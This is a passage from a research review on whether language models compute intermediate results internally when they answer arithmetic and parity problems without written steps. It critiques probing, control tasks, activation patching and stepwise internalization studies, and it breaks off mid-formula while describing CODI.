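*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) extended the wave probes from the initial vectors to the hidden states of six models reading ordinary sentences. The probes identified the numbers with over 80% accuracy in nearly all cases, and most of the poor scores were in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer usually worked on the others. This suggests that researchers could check for intermediate results by training a probe on numbers that appear in the text and applying it, unchanged, to results that don't. Such a probe would have had no chance to learn addition. If it failed, though, the reason might be that the model encodes computed numbers differently from numbers it has read.

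The value a probe reads may also differ from the one the model goes on to write. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-4B's hidden states at each digit of the answer as it added three ten-digit numbers. From a single hidden state, simple probes could read the column sum, the carry, the correct digit and the digit the model was about to write, even when the two digits differed. The model may have had the correct digit and lost it, or the probe may have worked it out from the column sum and the carry, which together determine it. The second explanation is more plausible if the probe is a small neural network.

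### What the standard checks can settle

Language researchers worked on these problems long before anyone probed for implicit reasoning. Their best-known remedy is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever it occurred, and trained the probes again. Since the random labels have no linguistic meaning, a probe can only memorize them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real labels and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5.

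This supports the preference for simple probes, but control tasks measure how easily a probe memorizes, so they would not expose a probe that does the addition itself. A similar control for D could assign a random label to each pair of starting value and first added number. A linear probe given clean copies of both numbers would score 100% on the real values of D but near chance on the random labels, because no weighted sum reproduces a random table. Its selectivity would be high even though the model had not computed D.

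Other critics question the control itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control, so the best possible model for the control only memorizes each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggest the opposite.

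Researchers still use the method, adapting the controls to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of thought will produce the right answer when inserted into a direct-answer run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. To account for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control.

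Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how accurate it becomes. Their measure is the number of bits one person needs to send the correct labels to another when both have the hidden states. Without learning, sending 1,600 labels with 20 possible values takes 1,600 × log₂ 20, or about 6,915 bits. In the version they call online coding, the sender transmits a small first block at the same log₂ 20 bits per label. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one, and so on with ever larger blocks. If the hidden states show the labels clearly, the probe learns early and the total number of bits is small.

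On one ELMo layer, a probe scored 97.5% on real word classes and 91.9% on random labels, a seemingly modest difference. But encoding the real labels took 96 kilobits, while encoding the random ones took 515. On the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels, but the real ones still had the shorter code.

For arithmetic, description length would mainly help in interpreting low scores. If a probe's predictions are still improving quickly when the data run out, its low score partly reflects the shortage of data. Description length helps less with high scores, because a probe needs to find a direction along which D varies, and clean copies of E and −5 provide one just as a stored D would.

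For the same reason, no linear probe can distinguish these two cases at a single layer and token. If E and −5 are both linearly readable there, then by definition so is D, and any later part of the model could also read D with a weighted sum. Comparing scores across layers can help a little, because if D remains readable at a layer where E no longer is, the probe can't be adding −5 to a copy of E.

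Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, ask what a hidden state adds to information that the researcher already has. They train one probe on a baseline B together with the hidden state h, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of h. The measure is

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the probe's performance. They avoid the standard measure of shared information, mutual information, because it ignores how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted document shares as much of it with the document's topic as the readable version does. In Yu's problems, the prompt determines every result, so by that measure all the information about C is there before the model does any work. Hewitt and colleagues measure only what a chosen type of probe can use.

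The natural baseline for Yu's problems is the list of signed input numbers. A linear probe on those numbers alone already gets every result right, so the measure is zero whether or not the model has computed anything. The method would be more useful on problems whose results are not weighted sums of the inputs, such as products of two variables or remainders. A linear probe would do poorly there with the input numbers alone, and a large gain from the hidden state would be good evidence that the model had done some of the computation. Researchers would still want to compare the result with one from an untrained network, since Belinkov notes that probes can extract a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights.

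None of these methods shows whether the model uses the value. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, uses a property by removing information about it. They trained a linear probe for the property and deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe could do appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT still predicted words, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

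Removing information about coarse word classes reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions reduced it only to 89.7%, so the model evidently depended on that information. A probe could also predict with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with the property's importance to the model.

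Deletion removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers sometimes recovered the deleted property from what was left. It can also remove too much. The researchers had to delete 738 directions to erase the labels of grammatical relations, and deleting that many at random cut BERT's accuracy to 12%.

If the hidden state contains only copies of E and −5, deleting the direction for their sum, D, damages both copies. The model might then answer wrongly because it lost its input numbers, and the experimenter could mistake the error for proof that the model had been using D.

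## Whether a right answer needs the intermediate results

A model can work out the answer without forming D, C and B, although Yu's suggestion that the prompted Qwen model relies on experience assumes it can't. In the running example, a model can add the five signed numbers in any order. It could start with the last four, where −5 + 2 = −3, 5 − 1 = 4 and −3 + 4 = 1, then add 8 to get 9. Its intermediate results would be −3, 4 and 1, but Yu's probes looked for 3, 5 and 10. This method gives the right answer to every problem in Yu's set, so a model that used it would not be guessing.

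### Adding in pairs

Adding in pairs also takes fewer rounds, because each round halves how many numbers are left. Five numbers need three rounds and a thousand need ten. A transformer may need even fewer layers, because attention can average a whole list in one layer, and the sum is the average times the length of the list.

A model that works in pairs can still end up with D, C and B. Suppose it keeps one number for each equation. In the first round, it adds to each number the number directly to its left. In the second, it adds the number two places to the left, and in the third, the number four places to the left.

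| | E | D | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question | 8 | −5 | +2 | +5 | −1 |
| After one round | 8 | 3 | −3 | 7 | 4 |
| After two rounds | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| After three rounds | 8 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

C is correct after the second round because 8 + (−3) = 5, a calculation that doesn't use D. The correct values appear from left to right even though the model never computes a result from the previous one. In Yu's trained Mistral, the intermediate results also became readable in order, but that order alone doesn't prove the model computed each one from the previous one. Under the scheme in the table, C and B would become readable together, so finer measurements might distinguish this scheme from step-by-step computation.

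### When an equation subtracts a variable

Suppose the fourth equation were B = 20 − C, a form that Yu's problems never use. C is still 5, so B is 15 and A is 14. A model that adds the numbers with their printed signs would get 8 − 5 + 2 + 20 − 1 = 24. The correct sum is −8 + 5 − 2 + 20 − 1 = 14, because subtracting C reverses the sign of every number that went into C.

The sign of each number now depends on how many later equations subtract a variable, and reverses only if that count is odd. This is awkward for a transformer, because the hidden state at the 8 can't depend on the equations after it.

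Even so, the model can get the right answer without computing D, C or B. It can treat each equation as an instruction and merge neighbouring instructions before applying them to a number. "Subtract 5, then add 2" becomes "subtract 3", and "subtract from 20, then subtract 1" becomes "subtract from 19". Merging these two shorter instructions gives 19 − (x − 3), or 22 − x, and with x = 8 the answer is 14.

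The order of the instructions matters here, because adding 2 to x and then subtracting the result from 20 gives 18 − x, while the reverse order gives 22 − x. But the model can merge any two neighbouring instructions first without changing the answer, which is all that working in pairs requires.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

Theorists study chains like these as semiautomata. A semiautomaton has a set of states, a set of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol. In Yu's problems, the state is the current value and the symbols are the added numbers. With 20 possible values, any instruction, not just addition, can be written as a table with 20 entries, and merging two such tables gives another table of the same size.

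A transformer can simulate any semiautomaton with far fewer layers than steps. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof that the required depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps adds only a fixed number of layers. However, for a semiautomaton with no special structure, the known construction needs feed-forward networks whose width grows with the square of the number of states.

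Merging instructions doesn't help when the merged instruction takes as much work as the original ones. This appears to be true of repeated squaring, one of the tasks that Li, Liu and colleagues tested. Suppose each step squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by some very large N. Ten steps raise the first number to the power 1,024, and the obvious way to compute that is to square ten times. A table of all possible outcomes would be impossibly large.

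People believe such tasks need depth or written steps mainly because no one has found a faster parallel method. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they require, but they can rarely prove that two classes differ. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow notes that a major new proof still provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

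For chains as short as Yu's, we can't tell from a model's depth which method it uses. Mistral has 32 layers and Qwen has 80, which is enough either to compute four results one after another or to combine the numbers in pairs. A correct answer is better evidence of intermediate results when a short chain mixes operations that are hard to combine, such as multiplication and remainders, because working through the steps is then probably the easiest method to learn.

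### Two models trained on the same arithmetic

To test which method a model learns, Lin and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on questions and answers, with no written steps. A typical problem is "m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m, b = z + 22, what is b?". All arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts), so random guessing scores about 4%. The first equation combines two numbers and counts as a step, so a five-step problem has five operations, one more than Yu's.

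The training problems had one to five steps. For each length from two to five steps, the researchers generated 25,000 templates and gave each two sets of variable names. They excluded test problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem, apart from the first step, so the model couldn't start from a memorized partial result.

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model reached 100% accuracy on new problems of up to five steps. It scored 99% on six-step problems and nearly 90% on seven-step problems, although its training data included none that long.

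To find out how it did this, the researchers used activation patching, with no linear probes. They took the replacement hidden states from a run with one number in the question changed, and measured the effect as

(L_original − L_patched) / L_original,

where L is the score the model gives to the original correct answer before the softmax. Replacing a single hidden state had little effect, so they replaced blocks of two neighbouring tokens by two neighbouring layers.

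The effects were concentrated at the end of each equation and moved to higher layers from one equation to the next. This would be expected if the model computed each result as its equation ended and passed it on, but it could also happen if the model passed along the input numbers. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison. The original equations, a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, give d = 15. One altered version, a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10, changes the numbers but leaves d at 15. Another, a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4, gives d = 9. Patching after the second equation mattered much less when d was unchanged, as expected if the model passes on only the value of d.

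This is stronger evidence than a probe score. A linear probe can calculate d from copies of the inputs, but those copies would differ between 4 + 6 + 5 and 4 + 1 + 10. The small effect suggests that later equations receive the result and little information about its inputs. The model also failed completely when each token could attend only to the six tokens of its own equation, and its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached back into the previous equation.

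The researchers then trained on shuffled equations. Accuracy on problems in forward order fell from 100% at two steps to 87% at three, 57% at four and 43% at five. Accuracy was similar in reverse and random order. Nearly all the errors came from problems that subtract a variable. The table shows accuracy on five-step problems in random order, by the number of equations that subtract a variable. The second and third models started from pretrained weights, and the second also trained on 500,000 different five-step templates.

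| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained, more data | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

The first row is close to what a model would score if it added up the numbers with their printed signs. Lack of practice doesn't explain the low score, because the model did badly on the most common type of five-step training problem. Each equation after the first had a one-in-four chance of subtracting a variable, so about 42% of the five-step training problems contained exactly one such equation and only 32% contained none.

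Lin and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding from the other rows that bigger models and more data don't solve the problem. Adding up printed signs would get about 4% of problems with four subtracted variables right, but these models get 44% and 61% right, so they must be doing something better at least some of the time. Such problems also made up only about 0.4% of the five-step training problems, so lack of practice is a plausible reason for the remaining errors on them.

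Patching a pretrained GPT-2 Medium on three-step problems also suggests a mixed method. When the equations only added variables or subtracted numbers from them, the hidden states at the number tokens affected the answer, but those at the variable tokens didn't. In equations like "3 − b", the variable token mattered too. The model apparently used the variable's value when adding the printed numbers would give the wrong answer.

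### Shortcuts and guesses

Lin and colleagues say both models learned a shortcut, although the two models work differently. The model trained on shuffled equations adds up numbers and skips the intermediate results. The model trained on equations in a fixed order does compute them, but the researchers argue that it never has to keep track of variables, because the value it needs always comes from the previous equation. They object that each method works only on problems with a certain pattern, not that the models compute nothing.

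The table compares some possible methods on chains like these.

| Method | Forms D, C and B? | Works if a variable is subtracted? | Works if the equations are shuffled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a memorized answer | No | Only on familiar problems | Only on familiar problems |
| Adding the numbers with their printed signs | No | No | Yes |
| Using the previous equation's result | Yes | Yes | No |
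| Merging instructions in pairs | Not necessarily | Yes | Only after finding the right order |
| Tracking each variable and its value | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Probing for D, C and B is a poor test of whether a model reasons in a way that generalizes. A probe would detect these values in a model that uses the previous equation's result, but that model would fail if someone reordered the question. Another model could solve all the forward problems by merging instructions, even though the probe would detect no intermediate values.

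In automata theory, a "shortcut" is a shallow network that simulates many steps in a few layers. Such a network can be exactly right on every input, so the term doesn't imply a flaw.

Lin and colleagues tested four large models, including Qwen and GPT-4o, on three-step problems. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variable to about 30% on problems with two. It did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variable than on three-step problems with two. The researchers infer that large models also rely on adding up the numbers.

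That may well be right, but the only evidence here is accuracy. A model that worked through every step in order, but got "3 − C" right only 55% of the time, would also score about 30% on problems with two such equations. The wrong answers would be more informative. In the earlier example with B = 20 − C, a model that adds up printed signs should answer 24, while a model that makes a mistake in one subtraction could produce many different numbers. Yu's format tests are slight evidence against a plain sum, since reversing the equations lowered Qwen's accuracy and a sum shouldn't depend on their order.

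### What training without the steps produces

If a correct answer doesn't require the intermediate results, a model trained by removing written steps might stop computing them. Two theoretical papers from 2026 study this on the same task, parity, and arrive at networks that work in opposite ways.

In a parity task, the input is a string of bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. The learner has to discover the positions from examples. This is very hard from questions and answers alone because, when the bits are random, a learner that knows all but one of the positions still can't predict the answer better than chance. Written steps that give the parity of smaller groups of positions make the search manageable.

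*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* arranges the written steps as a tree. For 16 secret positions, the first level has eight steps, each combining two bits. The next two levels have four steps and two steps, and the last level is the answer. Training begins with all the steps visible and then blanks out one level at a time, so it needs log₂ k stages for k secret positions. The usual method, which removes steps one by one, needs about k.

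By the theorem, a transformer with log₂ k layers, trained this way, computes the parity with an error that approaches zero as the input grows. For an n-bit input, each stage needs slightly more than n² examples. Without intermediate steps in the training data, no method that learns from slightly inexact gradients can do appreciably better than chance if the numbers of examples and training steps grow only as a power of n.

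The proof makes strong assumptions about the network. Attention depends only on token positions, and training adjusts only the attention weights. The researchers fix the feed-forward step in advance as a function that takes the average of two bits (written as +1 or −1) and returns their product. They also specify which layer writes to which level of the tree, let each step use only lower levels, and round the attention weights to whole numbers after every update.

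In their experiment, a four-layer network of this kind learned to compute the parity of the bits at 16 secret positions out of 30 with 100% accuracy. At each layer, attention concentrated on the two values that the corresponding written step would have combined. This network computes the intermediate results inside its layers, but its design nearly forces it to, because a blank token remains in place of every removed step and each layer is assigned a level of the tree.

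Tsilivis and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a network with a single layer. Their written steps give the parity of the first secret position, then of the first two, and so on. Training removes these steps one at a time from the beginning and leaves no blanks. The finished network computes

σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d),

where x₁ … x_d are the input bits, the weights w pick out the secret positions, and the fixed function σ gives 0 for even totals and 1 for odd ones. If the secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the written steps would be 1, 1, 0 and 1. The network adds the bits to get 3 and outputs 1 because 3 is odd. It doesn't compute the partial parities at all, and it is right on every possible input.

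This proof also simplifies a great deal. Attention again depends only on position, the researchers supply σ ready-made, and they round the weights after each stage. It still shows that a network can start by writing its steps, gradually stop writing them during training, and end up with a method that doesn't contain them.

The same paper reports experiments with ordinary trainable feed-forward networks. The main task was to add 15, 20 or 25 numbers modulo n, which is similar to Yu's chains except that the total wraps around. The researchers trained four-layer transformers in three ways, with 30 random starting points each, and counted a run as a success if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

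Models failed when trained on questions and answers alone but succeeded when trained with written steps. Gradually removing those steps often produced models that answered correctly without writing any. Some runs succeeded even with a one-layer transformer, where the answer position can draw only on the original input tokens because no earlier layer exists to compute partial results at other positions. These one-layer models can't have reached the answer by computing each intermediate total from the previous one.

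Lin and colleagues' model learned from questions and answers alone, but it had easier examples than the runs in which direct training failed. Its training set included chains of every length from one to five, so it could learn short ones first. The failed runs had to learn from chains of at least 15 steps.

When Tsilivis and colleagues kept the number of parameters roughly constant, wider networks succeeded more often than deeper ones, and 25-layer networks did poorly even on chains of 25 steps. If the models had computed one removed step per layer, extra layers should have helped most.

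Prime values of n were also harder. Models learned to add modulo 14, 15 or 16 more readily than modulo 11 or 13. The researchers suspect this is because some remainders split into smaller ones. For example, a number's remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 together determine its remainder modulo 12, so a network can keep two small running counts instead of one large one. Remainders modulo 11 can't be split this way. The researchers prove that a transformer can represent the task more compactly when the remainder splits, but not that the trained models use the split.

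When the researchers changed how they drew the numbers to shift the total, the models without written steps failed much more often than those that wrote their steps. In the examples they plot, performance on such inputs declined as training removed more steps. A model that adds everything first and takes the remainder at the end would have this weakness. The total of 25 random numbers from 0 to 6 can be anything from 0 to 150, but it falls between 55 and 95 about 95% of the time, so the model gets little practice at finding remainders outside that range. A model that takes the remainder after each addition never handles a number above 12.

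A model trained by stepwise internalization can answer accurately even if probes find no intermediate results. By its last stage, the training rewards only the right answer, so whether the intermediate results remain depends on the task, the architecture and the particular training run. Yu found readable steps in Mistral, but other models trained the same way may not have them.

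## Multiplication learned with and without removed steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared two small transformers that differ only in whether their training included written steps. Each has two layers with four attention heads per layer (heads are attention operations that run in parallel). The researchers trained both from scratch on the same 80,800 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. These are about 0.1% of all possible pairs, so memorizing them would hardly help with new ones.

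Bai and colleagues trained one model by removing eight tokens of the written steps per epoch. After 13 epochs, it answered all 1,000 test problems correctly. The other model saw only questions and answers. It got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the products, and it was no better after 60 epochs than after 13. A larger model with 12 layers and eight heads also stayed at about 1%. A much larger model may still do better, since Bai and colleagues cite one with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning.

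### The running sum in each column

Bai and colleagues looked for a value that comes up in long multiplication when you work column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k collects the products of all digit pairs whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all i + j = k.

Adding the carry from the previous column gives the running sum:

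ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁.

The answer's digit cₖ is ĉₖ mod 10, and the next carry rₖ is the whole-number part of ĉₖ/10. For 12 × 34, the columns work out as follows.

| k | Products | sₖ | Carry in | ĉₖ | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 0408, or 408. Four-digit factors produce much larger values in the middle columns. Column 3 adds four products, so ĉ₃ can exceed 300.

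A model that has ĉₖ needs nothing else from the columns to the right, because ĉₖ already includes their effect. But computing ĉₖ requires every product aᵢbⱼ with i + j ≤ k, and the digits in those products are scattered across the question. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency and attribute the failure of ordinary training to it.

The steps the researchers removed during training follow a different method. For 12 × 34, they give the row products 48 and 360 and then the total, 408, but not the column 1 sum, 10. If the internalized model forms column sums, it has not simply moved its written steps into its layers. It may also hold the row products, but the researchers did not probe for them.

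### Reading the running sum with a probe

For each of the digits c₂ to c₆, the researchers trained a linear regression probe with one weight vector wₖ, fitted so that wₖ · h came as close as possible to ĉₖ. Here h is the second layer's hidden state, after attention and before the feed-forward network, at the position where the model predicts cₖ. The average distance between the probe's output and the true value was much smaller for the internalized model than for the answer-only model.

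Products are a harder test for the probe than Yu's additions because no weighted sum of a and b equals ab, although one can get fairly close. For random digits, the best weighted sum is 4.5a + 4.5b − 20.25, which gives 47.25 for 7 × 8 instead of 56. This approximation accounts for about 83% of the variation both in the products and in a column's sum. In column 3, always guessing the average sum gives a typical error of about 40, while a probe given only clean copies of the digits could reduce this to about 16.5.

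A lower error than the failing model's is therefore a weak standard, because the internalized model could meet it just by bringing the right digits together. Bai and colleagues compare the two models with each other but not with a probe trained on the digits alone, which would have been an easy baseline to compute. A probe's output determines the digit only if it is within half a unit of ĉₖ.

Even a perfect score would leave some of the work in doubt. The carry can be written as

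rₖ₋₁ = (ĉₖ₋₁ − cₖ₋₁) / 10,

and both models write the lowest digit first, so cₖ₋₁ is already on the page when they predict cₖ. Applying this formula repeatedly turns ĉₖ into a weighted sum of the digit products and the answer digits written so far. A linear probe could do that sum itself. Its success would show that the model had multiplied the right digits and collected the products, but the model might not have added them up yet.

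### How the model gathers the products

The researchers also changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how much the score of each answer digit moved, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the internalized model, the middle digits of the answer responded to the early digits of the question. In the answer-only model, they mostly didn't. This test can explain why the second model fails, but it shows little about how the first one succeeds, because any model that multiplies correctly has to respond to every digit that matters, whatever method it uses.

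The attention patterns are more specific. For example, computing the answer digit c₂ requires a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus a carry that depends mainly on a₁b₀ and a₀b₁. In the first layer, at the token b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁ and another to a₀ and b₂. At b₀, the heads attend to a₂ and b₀, and at c₀ they attend to the two pairs needed for the carry. In the second layer, at the position that predicts c₂, two heads attend to the tokens b₀, b₂ and c₀, where the first layer has gathered those pairs. Attention forms similar trees for the other answer digits. Bai and colleagues describe this as storing partial products and fetching them later.

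These patterns, averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, show which tokens the information comes from, but not that the stored values are products. A head that divides its attention between two digits outputs a weighted average of their vectors, αA + (1 − α)B. This average identifies both digits, but another component, presumably one of the feed-forward networks, still has to multiply them.

With only two layers, the model also can't pass most running sums from one column to the next. Attention in the second layer reads the first layer's output at earlier tokens, so if ĉ₁ first appears in the second layer, the position that predicts c₂ can't read it. That position has to collect a₁b₀ and a₀b₁ again, and the attention pattern for c₂ shows that it does. The model can reuse the digits already written because each one enters again at the first layer. The internalized model therefore seems to rebuild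 each running sum from its parts rather than update the previous one, as a person would.

### Training a model to predict the running sum

The answer-only model learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost at once and c₂ some time later. It never learned c₃ to c₆, even though by then those digits were the only remaining source of error for training to correct. To test whether the model was stuck because it lacked the running sums, Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer model on questions and answers with an added term in the loss (the quantity that training minimizes):

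L = L_answer + λ · average of (z − ĉₖ)².

L_answer is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, z is a weighted sum of one attention head's output, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The average is over the eight answer digits and two heads in the second layer. The weights in z are trained along with the model, so the model learns to make ĉₖ readable from those heads.

With this extra loss, the model answered 99% of problems correctly without ever being given written steps. It learned the digits roughly from the outside in, with c₅ last. Its attention formed a similar tree, but one head also attended at once to all the digits needed for an answer digit, so its method probably differs slightly from the internalized model's.

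This result shows that a two-layer transformer can implement a method that works, and that ordinary training fails to find it. The extra loss worked on the same architecture, so these models can't have failed because their architecture was unable to store and retrieve intermediate information. *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago article about the study, nevertheless attributes the failure partly to that limitation.

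The experiment also makes it more plausible that forming the running sum is a good way to learn multiplication, but it does not prove that the internalized model uses the direction the probe found. In the model with the extra loss, ĉₖ is readable because the researchers trained it to be, whereas the internalized model was not trained on that target. Testing the internalized model would require changing its hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer digit changed to match. The experiment also does not show that the benefit is specific to ĉₖ. Any training signal that forces the model to connect distant digits might help, and the written row products evidently do.

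Helping a small model find a method doesn't remove the limits on what it can represent. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies this on a different problem, finding a path through a graph. With stepwise internalization, a model with 1.6 million parameters perfectly solved simple graphs with paths of up to six nodes, but its performance collapsed on deeper graphs and on graphs with more branches.

Gradual removal may not be essential either. Tsilivis and colleagues found that a transformer can learn to answer directly by training on a fixed mixture of short and long written chains, with no schedule for removing steps.

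### Learning multiplication from answers alone

The answer-only model in this comparison fails at the task, so a probe's failure to find its running sums is unsurprising. If ĉₖ could be read accurately from the second layer, the model would only need to take its last digit to be right. A model that learns the task from answers alone would be more informative. If it also formed intermediate results, then removing written steps would be one of several ways to produce them.

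Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer transformers of this kind on a million four-digit multiplications, chosen so that problems with many carries were common. When they put a space between neighbouring digits, so that 5608 became "5 6 0 8", three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% of products exactly right. Without the spaces, a single run got 1% right.

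| Model | Layers | Digit written first | Correct products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, steps removed gradually | 2 | Lowest | 100% |
| Same, answers only | 2 | Lowest | about 1% |
| Same, answers and running-sum loss | 2 | Lowest | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, answers only, no spaces | 6 | Highest | 1% |
| Same, answers only, with spaces | 6 | Highest | 89% |

The model with spaces writes the highest digit first, so it must compute the carries before writing any of the lower digits. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that the spaces help because the model predicts each digit from the space before it, and that token has no other function. Without spaces, the hidden state at one digit must both represent that digit and predict the next. The spaces could also help by giving the model more positions to compute in, as the blank tokens do in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize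 Chain-of-Thought*.

In the successful model, the hidden states at the space before a middle digit form a ring. After the fourth layer, their order around the ring follows the size of the carry into that column. After the last layer, they are grouped by the digit the model will write next.

The researchers then used activation patching to check whether the model depends on these states. They paired problems that had the same column sum sₖ (or the closest available) but carries of 10 and 5. They replaced the hidden state at the space before c₃ in the carry-10 problem with the one from the carry-5 problem. The answer digit changed to the one implied by the smaller carry in 46% of cases when they patched after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth.

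This patching experiment is the kind of intervention missing from the study of the two-layer models, but it doesn't show exactly which value the state holds. Satariyan and colleagues note that, because the column sums match, the patched state could hold either the carry or the running sum that includes it (ĉₖ). The result would also be the same if the state already held the finished digit, though this is less likely after the fourth layer than after the fifth, because the states after the fourth layer are ordered by carry.

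After the third and fourth layers, patching the space before c₄ had no effect, but patching the space before c₅ changed c₄ as predicted in 36% to 39% of cases. The model predicts c₅ from that token, and c₅, like c₄, depends on the carry into column 4, so the token apparently holds information used for both digits.

So a model can learn to compute something like the running sum without any written steps in its training. The comparison with the internalized model is imperfect, because the model trained without steps is larger, saw over ten times as many examples and writes its digits in the opposite order. A closer comparison would probe two models of the same design that both multiply well, one internalized and one trained only on answers.

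Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line. If the digit products are laid out in a grid instead, every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from binary numbers of two to six bits and made no errors when tested on 4,096-bit numbers. Wei regards both stepwise internalization and the running-sum loss as partial repairs.

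The success with spaces supports the idea that layout matters. But Wei's network applies its rule repeatedly, about n + 2 times for n-bit numbers, and learns from correct intermediate grids, which makes it more like explicit chain-of-thought than silent reasoning. A two-layer transformer still has to gather distant digits in two rounds of attention, and the transformers that Wei trained on the same grid failed on longer numbers.

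### The same running sums in a prompted model

All of these networks learned only multiplication, so their results do not establish what a general-purpose model computes when told to answer immediately. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, looked for the running sums in one general-purpose model, Gemma4-12B-it, told to give only the result. The problems multiplied a two-digit number by a single digit. For 47 × 6 = 282, the running sums are ĉ₀ = 42 and ĉ₁ = 24 + 4 = 28.

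They searched the hidden states for a small set of directions along which swapping values between two problems would change ĉ₁. In the later layers, these swaps controlled ĉ₁ almost perfectly, but the model's complete answers changed correctly much less often. They conclude that ĉ₁ can be manipulated but is not enough by itself to produce the answer.

The control over ĉ₁ is weaker evidence of an intermediate step than it seems, because when the multiplier has one digit, ĉ₁ is the answer without its last digit. The answers to the paired problems also shared their last two digits, as 282 and 182 do, so the swap only had to change the first digit, which the model was about to write. ĉ₀ is a better test, because 42 is not part of 282. Its influence was clearest around layer 36 of 48, but interventions on the multiplication values generally had less control over the full answer than similar interventions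 on addition and subtraction.

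## Models trained to reason in continuous thoughts

Stepwise internalization deletes the written steps without replacing them, so the finished model has only the prompt tokens, each of which passes through the layers once. Coconut and CODI, two later training methods, keep a few positions between the question and the answer. At each of these positions, the model takes as input the last-layer hidden state from the previous position instead of a token it has written. Researchers call this vector a continuous thought.

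A continuous thought enters at the first layer, like a written token, so the depth limit applies to each pass rather than to the whole calculation. With six thoughts, GPT-2 Small makes seven passes through its 12 layers to reach an answer, so a chain of dependent operations can run through up to 84 layers. The model could therefore compute one intermediate result per thought.

### Thoughts in place of steps

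*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). It follows the schedule of stepwise internalization, but stage k replaces the first k steps with k × c thoughts instead of just deleting them, where c is a small whole number. In the running example, with c = 1, the first stage would replace "D = 8 − 5 = 3" with one thought and train the model to continue with "C = 3 + 2 = 5". By the last stage, only the answer follows the thoughts. Training scores only the written tokens, so a thought has to help the model predict what comes next but doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

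Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, did away with the stages. One network learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six thoughts and then the answer. The quantity to minimize is

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_match,

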